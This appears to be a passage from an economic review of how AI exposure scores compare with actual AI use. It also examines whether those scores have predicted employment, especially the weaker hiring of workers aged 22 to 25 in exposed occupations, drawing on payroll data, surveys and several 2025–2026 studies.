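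## How far actual AI use follows the scores

Capability-based scores estimate what AI could do. Researchers study how people actually use it mainly through AI companies' records and surveys of workers. Both sources show heavy use in computing and little in manual work, but they differ sharply on some highly exposed occupations, including data entry.

### How observed exposure works

The usage-based score in Anthropic's March 2026 paper is called *observed exposure*. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory started with O*NET's tasks and calculated the score in four steps.

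1. They kept only the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings class as feasible for a language model, with or without extra software.
2. They counted a feasible task as covered if it appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude.
3. They gave full weight to use in which Claude did the task by itself, and half weight to use in which it only assisted.
4. They averaged the results for each occupation, weighting each task by the share of working time it takes.

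Suppose an occupation has four tasks. The first takes 40% of working time, and users hand it over to Claude completely. The second takes 30%, and Claude assists with it. The third takes 20% and is feasible, but hardly anyone uses Claude for it. The fourth takes 10% and is not feasible. Assisted work counts half, so observed exposure is 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55, although 90% of the work is feasible. If users started handing over the second task completely, the score would rise to 0.70 without Claude being used for any new task.

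Giving assistance half weight assumes that it threatens jobs less than automation does. It also makes the score depend on how people access Claude. Anthropic (2025) classed as automated 77% of business use through its programming interface, which lets firms build Claude into their own software, and about half of use in its chat app.

By the 2023 ratings, language models could speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure there was only 33%. Observed exposure was zero for about 30% of all workers, including cooks and lifeguards.

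A task counts as covered once enough people use Claude for it, even if most workers in the occupation never do, so the 33% is not the share of computing work that AI does. Tasks that Claude only assists with get half weight, which lowers the figure. If all the covered tasks were of this kind, they would take up two-thirds of working time. The score also leaves out use of ChatGPT and other companies' models.

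The 2023 ratings did well at identifying where people would use AI. Tasks rated feasible made up 97% of the Claude use that Anthropic observed, including 68% for tasks that a language model could speed up without extra software. GPT-4 had rated only 56% of all O*NET tasks as feasible, including 14% that needed no extra software. People rarely use Claude for tasks rated infeasible, but these figures don't show that they use it for most of the feasible ones. For example, the ratings class authorising drug refills as fully feasible, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it.

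Coverage also doesn't measure how well Claude does the work. In January 2026, Anthropic tried adjusting for this by weighting tasks by Claude's success rate, which is lower for tasks that would take a person longer. With this adjustment, data entry keyers were still among the occupations in which Claude could do a large part of the job.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) compares observed exposure with survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users, though it has no newer figure for computing work. Anthropic asked them what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than observed exposure and lower than the 2023 ratings. Nearly six in ten expected the share to grow within a year. Respondents were not typical workers, since the survey excluded infrequent users and about 30% had computing jobs, compared with 4% of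 US workers.

### What workers say they use AI for

A company's records cover only its own users. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a survey of workers, including those who don't use AI. The researchers surveyed about 5,000 US adults online in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, and weighted the answers to match official data on the workforce.

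Each worker named their occupation and saw its ten most important O*NET activities. They then marked those that were part of their job, 4.7 on average, and those for which they regularly used generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound because people may not notice AI built into other software.

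They then tested how well older exposure scores predicted the share of workers using AI in each occupation.

| Score | Variation in adoption explained |
|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | 53% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, full credit for extra software | 50% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, half credit | 40% |
| Webb | 23% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, no credit | 5% |

A sixth score, which Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues built in 2018 to measure how well machine learning suited each occupation, explained less than 1%.

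The Eloundou score matched actual AI use far better with full credit for extra software than with none. This supports the researchers' decision to allow for such software, much of which did not exist when they made their ratings. Felten's score did best, but Rai found that it mostly measures how cognitive a job is. Some of its success may reflect office workers' greater use of AI compared with manual workers.

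The scores are much weaker at predicting whether an individual worker uses AI. A worker's detailed occupation explains less than 18% of the variation in whether they use it, and the best exposure scores explain only about half as much. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In about 80% of occupations, more than a fifth of workers use AI, but in about 60%, fewer than half do. Adoption is below half for about 97% of individual tasks and doesn't exceed 70% for any task.

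Some occupations were far from the level that their Eloundou score predicted.

| Occupation | Workers using AI, predicted | Workers using AI, reported |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

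Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers use AI less than predicted because they follow standard procedures, handle confidential data and may have modest technical skills. Chief executives can decide for themselves how to work. The figure for construction equipment operators is harder to believe. The survey includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

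Data entry and customer service are among the three most exposed occupations in Anthropic's data, but both have low adoption in the survey. Both results can be right, because an employer can automate data entry through Anthropic's programming interface without any of its data entry workers using AI. A survey of current workers also leaves out those who have already lost their jobs. Low adoption by workers therefore doesn't mean their jobs are safe.

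Adoption may deepen as people gain experience. Among workers who used AI for at least one task, those who had been using it six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users. Enthusiasts probably start earlier and also use AI for more tasks, so Bick and colleagues tried another test. They predicted each worker's AI use in their other tasks from what different people doing those tasks reported. When this predicted use was 10 percentage points higher, the worker was 5 to 7 points more likely to use AI for a given task. This suggests that people who learn to use AI for one task then try it on others, although enthusiasts may also choose jobs with more tasks that suit AI.

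### Whose conversations the records contain

The number of AI conversations about a task depends on how many people do the task, what share of them use AI, and how many conversations each user has. Suppose 1,000 people do one task and 20% of them use AI for it, while 100 people do another and 80% use AI. If each user has one conversation, the first task produces 200 conversations and the second 80, although the share using AI is four times as high for the second.

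It can also be hard to tell which task a conversation belongs to. A lawyer who asks AI to tidy up a contract is drafting a legal document, but the text of the conversation may look like editing. Bick and colleagues found that OpenAI's data put more than 15% of ChatGPT messages under "edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that include this task. The distribution of AI use across tasks in their survey correlated at 0.34 with Claude's records, 0.11 with ChatGPT's and 0.10 with Microsoft Copilot's.

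The mix of users also biases the usage data. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) compared each occupation's share of Claude conversations with its share of US employment. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of jobs but 32% of conversations in the consumer version of Claude and 52% in the business version. Food preparation workers account for 8.8% of jobs but 0.7% of conversations. A bigger sample of conversations would not fix this, because it would come from the same mix of users.

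The mix also changes over time. Between December 2024 and February 2026, about 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking based on Claude use. Anthropic released its programming tool, Claude Code, during this period, and Yin and Ogut think changes in who used Claude are the most likely explanation. But the records also cover five versions of the model, so some occupations may have moved because Claude became more capable.

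### Agreement with official projections

Anthropic checked observed exposure against the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth over the decade was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of additional coverage. At that rate, employment of computer programmers, who have 75% coverage, would grow about 4.5 points less than employment in an occupation with none. The 2023 ratings alone had no such relationship with the projections.

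Yin and Ogut repeated the comparison to see how much the result depended on who uses Claude. They divided each occupation's score by the ratio of its share of conversations to its share of employment. If an occupation had 2% of conversations and 1% of workers, for example, they halved its score. They also tried other measures of AI use in place of the score.

| Measure of exposure | Difference in projected growth per standard deviation (percentage points) |
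|---|---|
| Observed exposure | −0.70 |
| Observed exposure, reweighted to match employment | −0.38 |
| Microsoft Copilot use | −1.50 |
| ChatGPT use | +1.74 |
| Use reported in Bick and colleagues' survey | +1.67 |

Reweighting removes nearly half of the relationship. The last three measures leave out the 2023 feasibility ratings, so they are not direct substitutes for observed exposure. Even so, a researcher could conclude that the Bureau expects AI-exposed occupations to grow faster or slower than others, depending on whose users supplied the data.

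The correction has problems too. It raises the scores of occupations with many workers and few conversations, which puts cashiers among the most exposed, even though the number of people in a job does not change how exposed its tasks are to AI. Yin and Ogut also describe observed exposure as weighted by shares of conversations, whereas Anthropic says it counts a task as covered once use passes a threshold. The drop from 0.70 to 0.38 is good evidence that the result is sensitive to the mix of users, but not a precise estimate of the bias.

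Even a strong relationship would only show that a score agrees with a forecast. The Bureau's analysts adjust their projections for new technology, so they may share Anthropic's assumptions about which jobs AI will affect. The projections have also been only modestly accurate, so a score could match them perfectly and still predict employment poorly.

### The obstacles that slowed offshoring

Some of the obstacles that kept offshorable work in the United States now slow the adoption of AI.

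Data protection rules are one example. Firms hesitated to let people in other countries handle their records, and they have similar concerns about giving those records to an AI system. Health care also has strict rules about who is responsible for a decision. In Bick and colleagues' survey, about 5% of the workers who prescribe treatments or devices used AI for that task, compared with a prediction of 26%. Offshoring raised the question of which country's courts would hear a dispute, but with AI the harder question is often who is liable for the system's mistakes.

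Checking the results takes a lot of work with both offshoring and AI. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, AI does it almost instantly, and someone needs 20 minutes to check the result. AI then saves 40 minutes. If a person has to redo one result in four from scratch, the average saving falls to 25 minutes. If half have to be redone, it falls to 10. Like the coordination multiple in offshoring, the time spent checking and redoing work can make AI not worth using even when its output is usually good.

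*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that uses AI heavily. Many employees direct AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The share of employees' Claude sessions spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

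Firms also have to fit AI into the rest of their work, just as they had to coordinate with offices abroad. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees said that the most valuable uses often required reorganising jobs around AI. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site that summarised the interviews, describes an operations director at a large law firm who planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI but gave up after working out the costs.

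Tacit knowledge is another obstacle to both AI use and offshoring. When Anthropic asked Claude users what AI would never be able to do, the most common answers involved judgment and an understanding of the situation. The share of their work that people thought AI could do was about 10 percentage points lower among those with at least 15 years' experience than among those in their first year. Experienced workers may know more about what their jobs require, but they also have a reason to believe their experience is irreplaceable.

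The price of the technology matters most for physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. A robot exposure score based only on feasibility would therefore be even more misleading as a forecast than Blinder's index was. AI for office work doesn't need a new machine for each worker, so the need to check its output and reorganise work is probably a larger obstacle than price.

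### Where AI differs from foreign labour

Distance and time zones are no obstacle to AI, which can reply at any hour. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents at Anthropic spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond.

Demand for Indian programmers pushed up their wages, but demand for AI does not have the same effect, because an AI company can run more copies of a model without recruiting and training more people. It does need more computing power, which could become scarce or expensive. IESE's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (2026) points out that the data centres are concentrated in rich countries, especially the United States, whereas offshoring sent work to poorer ones.

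AI also changes much faster than the conditions for offshoring did, since changes in communications and foreign wages took years to alter the cost of moving a task abroad. At Anthropic, agents worked more hours than employees for the first time in March 2026, and by August they were working six times as many. Anthropic is an extreme case, but it shows how quickly people can hand more work to AI. An AI score may therefore be out of date within months, whereas Blinder could reasonably expect his scores to describe the technology for several years.

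Firms have already sent abroad some of the work most open to AI. To offshore a task, a firm usually has to write down instructions and find a way to check the results from a distance, and these steps also make the task easier to give to AI. According to Huxiu, nine of the companies Anthropic interviewed had cut outsourcing of work such as software development, customer service and legal services, though some of those suppliers may have been in the United States.

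India could lose the most jobs, with 5.8 million people working in IT services in 2025. In *Tomorrow's AI Won't Meet Today's World*, Hanney and Kim (2026) compared young and older workers in India, both in industries exposed to AI and in industries largely insulated from it, and found that entry-level IT employment had fallen since ChatGPT's launch. Their comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of any other shock that mainly affected young IT workers, such as the end of a hiring boom. If AI replaces work abroad first, a US occupation could have a high exposure score and lose few American jobs, because the most exposed part of its work had already moved abroad.

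Other outcomes are possible. IESE describes a model by the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamas in which the outcome depends on how capable AI becomes. If AI has only basic knowledge, poorer countries can use it for routine work while their most skilled people move into problem-solving, and these countries might even begin to export problem-solving services. If AI can solve harder problems, rich countries specialise further in that work and demand more routine services from abroad.

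### How quickly the obstacles could fall

Economists who expect slow effects often cite radiology. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, but radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, radiologists also check patients' histories, decide what is urgent and sign reports. In their book *Messy Jobs*, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu describe most jobs this way, as bundles of tasks that must be performed together.

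Others expect the obstacles to disappear quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of their own job AI would be able to do by 2030. More than half of Anthropic's staff answered at least 80%, compared with 5% of US workers.

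Anthropic's staff have seen more of what AI can do than most people, but they have unusual jobs. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of other US adults say it cuts the time for a suitable task by at least three quarters. Anthropic sells the technology and has built its work around it, so other firms may take much longer to get similar results. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong.

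Better models could reduce some of the obstacles directly. If AI makes fewer mistakes, people can spend less time checking its work, and if it can draw on more of a company's records, experienced staff may have less to explain. Better models will not by themselves change privacy law or professional liability, and a company will still have to reorganise its work. Bick and colleagues suggest that technology could help with these obstacles too, for example by making AI's output easier to audit or keeping confidential data private.

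In their survey, the share of workers using generative AI has risen since August 2024, but the average user used it at work for about as many hours a week in May 2026 as in November 2024. Hours of use are an imperfect measure of how much work AI does, especially if agents increasingly work unattended.

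## Whether AI exposure scores have predicted employment so far

AI-exposed occupations have not lost jobs overall since chatbots arrived, but several studies find that employers are hiring fewer young people into them. The scores have therefore predicted total employment poorly, but they have been a better guide to where young people would struggle to find work. Economists disagree about how much of the hiring decline is due to AI.

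### Employment in payroll records

The largest test uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose client firms employ more than 26 million people in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these firms, which had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 exposure ratings and measured employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

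Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth and by about 6% in the whole sample. The economists concluded that AI had not caused widespread job losses.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Relative to starting levels, employment in the exposed occupations therefore ended about 19% lower than in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

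The 19% is not a count of lost jobs, because some young people who would have gone into exposed occupations may have found other work. Each of them widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the exposed occupations and raising it in the others. The two exposed groups had about 57% of young workers in November 2022, and total employment of young workers fell by about 2%. If that total would have been the same without AI, and exposed and other occupations would each have shrunk by 2%, then employment in the exposed occupations would be about 9% lower than expected instead of 19%.

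### How the estimate changed

The 2025 versions of the paper gave smaller figures, first 13% and then 16%. These came from regressions that compared workers within the same firm, so that trouble at one company would not be mistaken for an effect of AI. The 19% figure comes from a simple comparison without that adjustment. The same comparison gave a gap of 15% in July 2025, so the gap grew by 4 percentage points in 11 months.

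This growth in the gap is useful evidence because the economists had already published the pattern. If the pattern had been a chance result of looking at many age groups, the gap would probably have shrunk as new data arrived. The growth is weaker evidence about the cause, since any lasting problem for young office workers could also have widened the gap.

The within-firm results have weakened. About 30% of the sample has no job title, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues now fill in many of the missing occupations from the same worker's other records. They also improved how they match ADP's job codes to the exposure scores. Under the August 2025 sample rules, the estimated fall for the most exposed fifth has shrunk from 11.7 log points to 5.3 (a log point is close to 1% for changes this small) and is no longer statistically significant. The fall for the second most exposed fifth is 12.8 log points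 and still significant.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also changed how they describe their results. In the abstract of the first version (2025), they called the results robust to alternative explanations. In the 2026 abstract, they add that the results weaken after adjusting for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that national surveys show a smaller gap.

The employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations is much larger in ADP payroll data than in national surveys. In the American Community Survey, employment of young workers grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The ADP gap for roughly the same period was 13.2 points. The gaps are similar for professional, information and financial firms, at 21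 points in the survey and 23 in ADP. The sources differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed occupations did 7 points worse in ADP and 25 points better in the survey.

The survey and ADP's data may disagree partly because the Census Bureau revised the survey's population weights in 2024 to improve its estimates of migration. Without weights, the survey shows a national gap of 4.7 points, still far below ADP's. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, and some young people may have found work at small firms outside the sample. The 19% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to the whole country.

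### Unemployment

Most studies of unemployment use the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households a month. In March 2026, Anthropic compared workers in the top quarter of observed exposure, its usage-based score, with the 30% who had no exposure. Unemployment among the exposed workers had risen slightly relative to the unexposed group since ChatGPT's release, but the change was not statistically significant.

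In a 2025 study for the think tank EIG, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag found even less sign of harm. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. They also found no increase in exposed workers leaving the labour force or moving to less exposed occupations.

Later data are less reassuring. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 review by economists at Stanford, repeats Eckhardt and Goldschlag's calculation with newer figures. Unemployment has now risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. The gap in favor of the most exposed workers has shrunk from 0.64 points to 0.08. If both calculations start from the same point, unemployment rose by almost half a point among the most exposed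 workers after early 2025 and fell slightly among the least exposed.

By November, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not leaving or losing jobs any faster than others. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) also found that job finding had slowed more in highly exposed occupations. A companion article, *Aggregate or Structural* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), attributes roughly half of the national slowdown in job finding since mid-2023 to less exposed workers, so AI cannot be the only cause.

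Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab looked for changes in the mix of occupations, because any major restructuring by AI should show up there. As of October 2025, the changes were unremarkable, according to Anthropic's summary.

| Study | Period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, ADP payrolls | Nov 2022 – June 2026 | Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths and the other three | Employment 19% lower |
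| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, American Community Survey | 2022–2024 | Ages 22–25, most and least exposed fifths | 2.2 points less growth, not significant |
| Anthropic | Late 2022 – early 2026 | Most exposed quarter and workers with no exposure | No significant difference in unemployment |
| EIG | 2022 – early 2025 | Most and least exposed fifths | Unemployment up 0.30 and 0.94 points |
| SIEPR | 2022–2026 | Most and least exposed fifths | Unemployment up 0.77 and 0.85 points |
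| Kaymak | Late 2022 – 2026 | More and less exposed occupations | Unemployment rose more in exposed ones |

### Why young workers may show an effect first

A firm that needs fewer people can stop hiring before it lays anyone off. This affects workers aged 22 to 25 most, because their number shrinks unless firms keep hiring young people. If the group is evenly spread by age, a quarter of its members turn 26 and leave it every year.

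Suppose an occupation has 100 workers aged 22 to 25. Each year 25 of them turn 26, another 15 leave, and employers hire 40 replacements. If employers cut hiring by a quarter, 90 young workers remain after a year. Now suppose the occupation also has 100 workers in their forties. About as many workers turn 40 as turn 50 each year, so employers need to replace only the 10 who quit or retire. The same cut in hiring leaves 97.5 workers. Employment falls four times as fast among the young workers, although employers cut hiring by the same proportion in both groups.

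ADP's records fit this account. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the separation rate, which counts departures for any reason, fell at least as much for young workers in exposed jobs as it did in unexposed jobs, while a gap in hiring opened after 2022. They also mention a possible exception in California. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), who use unemployment insurance claims to track job losses there in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees.

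Job losses among young workers in exposed occupations can be hard to see in total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and just over half of them were in the two most exposed groups. Even if the whole employment gap between exposed and unexposed young workers represented lost jobs, it would lower total employment by only about 1%.

Unemployment figures can miss a fall in hiring of young people. The Current Population Survey classifies unemployed people by their previous job, so someone looking for a first job has no occupation and no exposure score. Others who aren't hired stay in education, keep a job they had hoped to leave, or take work in a different field, so they aren't counted as unemployed. Anthropic measured the share of people aged 22 to 25 who started new jobs each month. The rate stayed at about 2% in occupations with no exposure and fell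 by about half a percentage point in the most exposed. Job finding in the exposed occupations was 14% lower on average in the period since ChatGPT's release than in 2022. Workers over 25 showed no similar fall. The 14% difference is barely statistically significant, and surveys often record job changes incorrectly.

Recent graduates should be especially vulnerable to a cut in hiring. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at unemployment among new graduates entering the labour market in June, July and August 2026. The rate was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not been searching added almost two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

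*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that among graduates in the most exposed subjects, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Earnings fell partly because these graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu's main comparisons average over all subjects, which would dilute a problem limited to a few of them. Employment rates also miss moves into lower-paying work, since a computing graduate who takes a job in a shop still counts as employed.

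### What size of effect the data could reveal

Anthropic estimates that its method could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point in unemployment between exposed and unexposed workers. The US labour force has about 170 million people, so 1 point in the most exposed quarter of workers is more than 400,000 people. The method would easily detect a doubling of unemployment in that group from 3% to 6%, which would be comparable to the Great Recession, but it would probably miss the loss of 200,000 jobs.

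The survey is much less precise for small groups. In a typical month it includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25. If it includes 35, the standard error of the count is about 6 people, or 17%. The number of young developers could therefore fall by 19% without being distinguishable from ordinary sampling error. Averaging several months helps, but less than it would if every month's respondents were new.

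The ADP payroll data cover millions of workers, but the regressions by Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare about 600 occupations, so the estimates are less precise than the number of workers suggests. Employment in each occupation changes for many reasons besides AI, and adding more workers per occupation would not remove that variation. For young workers, the comparison between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so it would usually miss a real gap of 5 points.

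Studies that find no effect rule out a large rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but not a moderate fall in hiring. Ozimek's test of offshoring had a similar limit and could have missed the loss of nearly two million jobs.

### Pandemic hiring and interest rates

Factors other than AI could also have reduced employment in AI-exposed occupations after 2022. Programmers, data entry keyers and customer service representatives, the three most exposed occupations in Anthropic's data, do work that Blinder considered largely offshorable. Technology companies, which employ many programmers, had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

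Timing is one reason to doubt that AI started the decline. In a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job postings in exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates that March. Morgan Frank and his coauthors reached a similar conclusion about timing in their 2026 paper, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*.

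Government payroll data raise the same problem. Tucker found less hiring of young workers in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release (as described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), but some of these trends may have begun before the release. An immediate effect would be surprising anyway, because few firms could have reorganised their hiring around a chatbot within weeks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations on ADP firms with records going back to 2018. The table shows how much less employment grew between November 2022 and June 2026 for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than for those in the least exposed fifth.

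| Adjustment | Difference in growth (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 8 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | 8 |
| Share of job postings offering remote work | −15.2 | 9 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 10 |
| Interest rates, remote job postings and college degrees together | −8.0 | 11 |

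Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little AI exposure. But the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on software companies. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is stronger evidence against interest rates as the explanation.

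Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also changes little, so a slump in technology hiring cannot explain the whole result. The pandemic is harder to rule out. By mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, because people in those jobs could keep working. This relative employment was back to its earlier level by November 2022 and then fell another 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the fall were just the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped once employment was back to normal.

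Whether the exposure score added information to a naive forecast depends on which past trend the forecast extends. The relative fall of 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022 was about 0.45 points a month. At that pace, the further fall by June 2026 would have been 19 points, slightly more than the actual fall, so the score added no information to this forecast. A forecast based on the change from 2018 to 2022 would have predicted almost no further fall, so the score added a great deal to it.

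SIEPR reports that once the economists add further controls, the declines in the Stanford study are not notable until 2024. AI explains a decline in 2024 better than one in 2022, because by 2024 the models were more capable and more firms were using them. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom could have started the slump in hiring, and AI could have prolonged it.

### Education and a general slump in hiring

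Adjusting for education weakens the result most, cutting the gap roughly in half. With all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically significant. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. Because graduates mostly enter exposed occupations, a decline in their skills could look like an effect of AI.

Adjusting for education could also remove part of a real effect. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, education is part of the reason an occupation is exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% college graduates, so the data include no mostly graduate occupations with low exposure to compare with the exposed ones, and can't show where in that range the effect lies.

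A general slump in hiring could produce a similar pattern without AI. People often enter less exposed jobs at 18 and are already working when they turn 22, while graduates still have to be hired at 22 or later. If every employer cut hiring equally, the number of young workers would fall faster in graduate jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they found a similar divergence in occupations that do not require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21. The result for the younger group is less certain because the sample is smaller.

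### Remote work and offshoring

Lambert and Schindler argue in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that remote work has reduced junior hiring, because new employees learn more slowly when their colleagues are at home, which makes inexperienced people less attractive to hire. Occupations suited to remote work are also likely to have high AI exposure scores, so studies that leave out remote work may attribute its effects to AI. In data from online professional profiles and job postings, the link between AI exposure and junior hiring became much weaker once Lambert and Schindler controlled for remote work.

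Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP's records and got the opposite result. Between 2019 and 2025, the junior share of new hires fell by 1.06 percentage points for each standard deviation of AI exposure. When they included remote work in the analysis, the fall was 1.52 points, and the negative link between remote work and the junior share disappeared. They attribute the conflicting results to differences in the data. Their analysis also defined junior workers by age, while the original used the seniority of the job.

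The ADP version has its own weakness, because almost half of the 1.06-point fall had already appeared in 2022, and nearly all of that year came before ChatGPT. The junior share was also 0.43 points lower in 2018 than in 2019, so the fall is only about 0.6 points when measured from 2018, and 2019 may have been an unusually good year for junior hiring in exposed jobs. Fairlie and Wu found signs that graduate unemployment in 2026 was linked to the availability of remote work, which adds some support for the remote-work explanation.

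Offshoring has received less attention than remote work as a possible explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers also grew more slowly in AI-exposed occupations that people cannot do from home, such as bank tellers and bookkeeping clerks. They take this as evidence that neither outsourcing nor remote work fully explains the slower growth. But work can move abroad even if nobody does it from home, and Blinder rated bookkeeping clerks as highly offshorable.

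None of the adjustments in the table measures offshoring directly. ADP's sample covers US workers, so a job that a bank moves to its Mumbai office disappears from the data. Offshoring could also explain why young workers suffered most, since junior staff often do work with clear instructions, which is the easiest to hand over. Adding Blinder's scores to the regression would be a simple test. If the link with AI exposure remained, offshorability would be a less likely explanation, although scores from 2007 would miss work that has become easier to move since then.

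### Evidence from actual AI use

Data on how people use AI can also help separate its effect on employment from other causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to distinguish occupations in which Claude mostly does tasks by itself from those in which it mostly assists. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation. Assistance had no significant relationship with employment in this age group, and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

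This pattern is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce it. However, it is not a successful forecast, because the usage records date from 2025 and later, after much of the decline had happened. The tasks that people hand over entirely to Claude may also be the easiest for firms to send abroad.

Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations also fell most in the states where people use Claude most, by about 19%. But states that adopt AI quickly may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

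Studies of AI adoption by firms have found little harm to employment. SIEPR cites a study by Kharazian, Simon and Stevens in which employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms adopted AI. Growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, so the growth does not show that AI created the jobs. Online postings for software developers, one of the most exposed occupations, have grown faster over the past year than postings for other jobs.

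Evidence from outside the United States is also mixed. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked workers' use of AI to records of their employers. They found that AI had changed how people spent their time at work, but not yet their employment, hours or earnings. In the United Kingdom, Klein Teeselink found negative effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs, much as in the American payroll data. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the Danish study tests the effects of adopting AI, while the British study tests the effects of being exposed to it. A study of existing workers could also easily miss young people whom no firm has hired.

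### One score or several

The choice of score affects results for unemployment more than results for young workers' employment. EIG tried five scores and found a relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers with only two of them. The rise was about 0.2 percentage points with Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 ratings and about 0.3 points with a similar score by Eisfeldt and colleagues. Language models produced both sets of ratings.

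Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried five alternatives to their main score, and employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10% to 13% with each. The decline is therefore not an accident of one rating method. The consistency is weaker evidence that AI is the cause, because most of the scores largely track office work, and anything that hurt young office workers would produce similar results.

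Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) used state unemployment insurance records from 2010 to 2020 to test whether AI exposure scores predicted unemployment risk and job separations. They found that individual scores did not, but that a combination of scores had substantial predictive power. They suggest that each score captures a different aspect of exposure.

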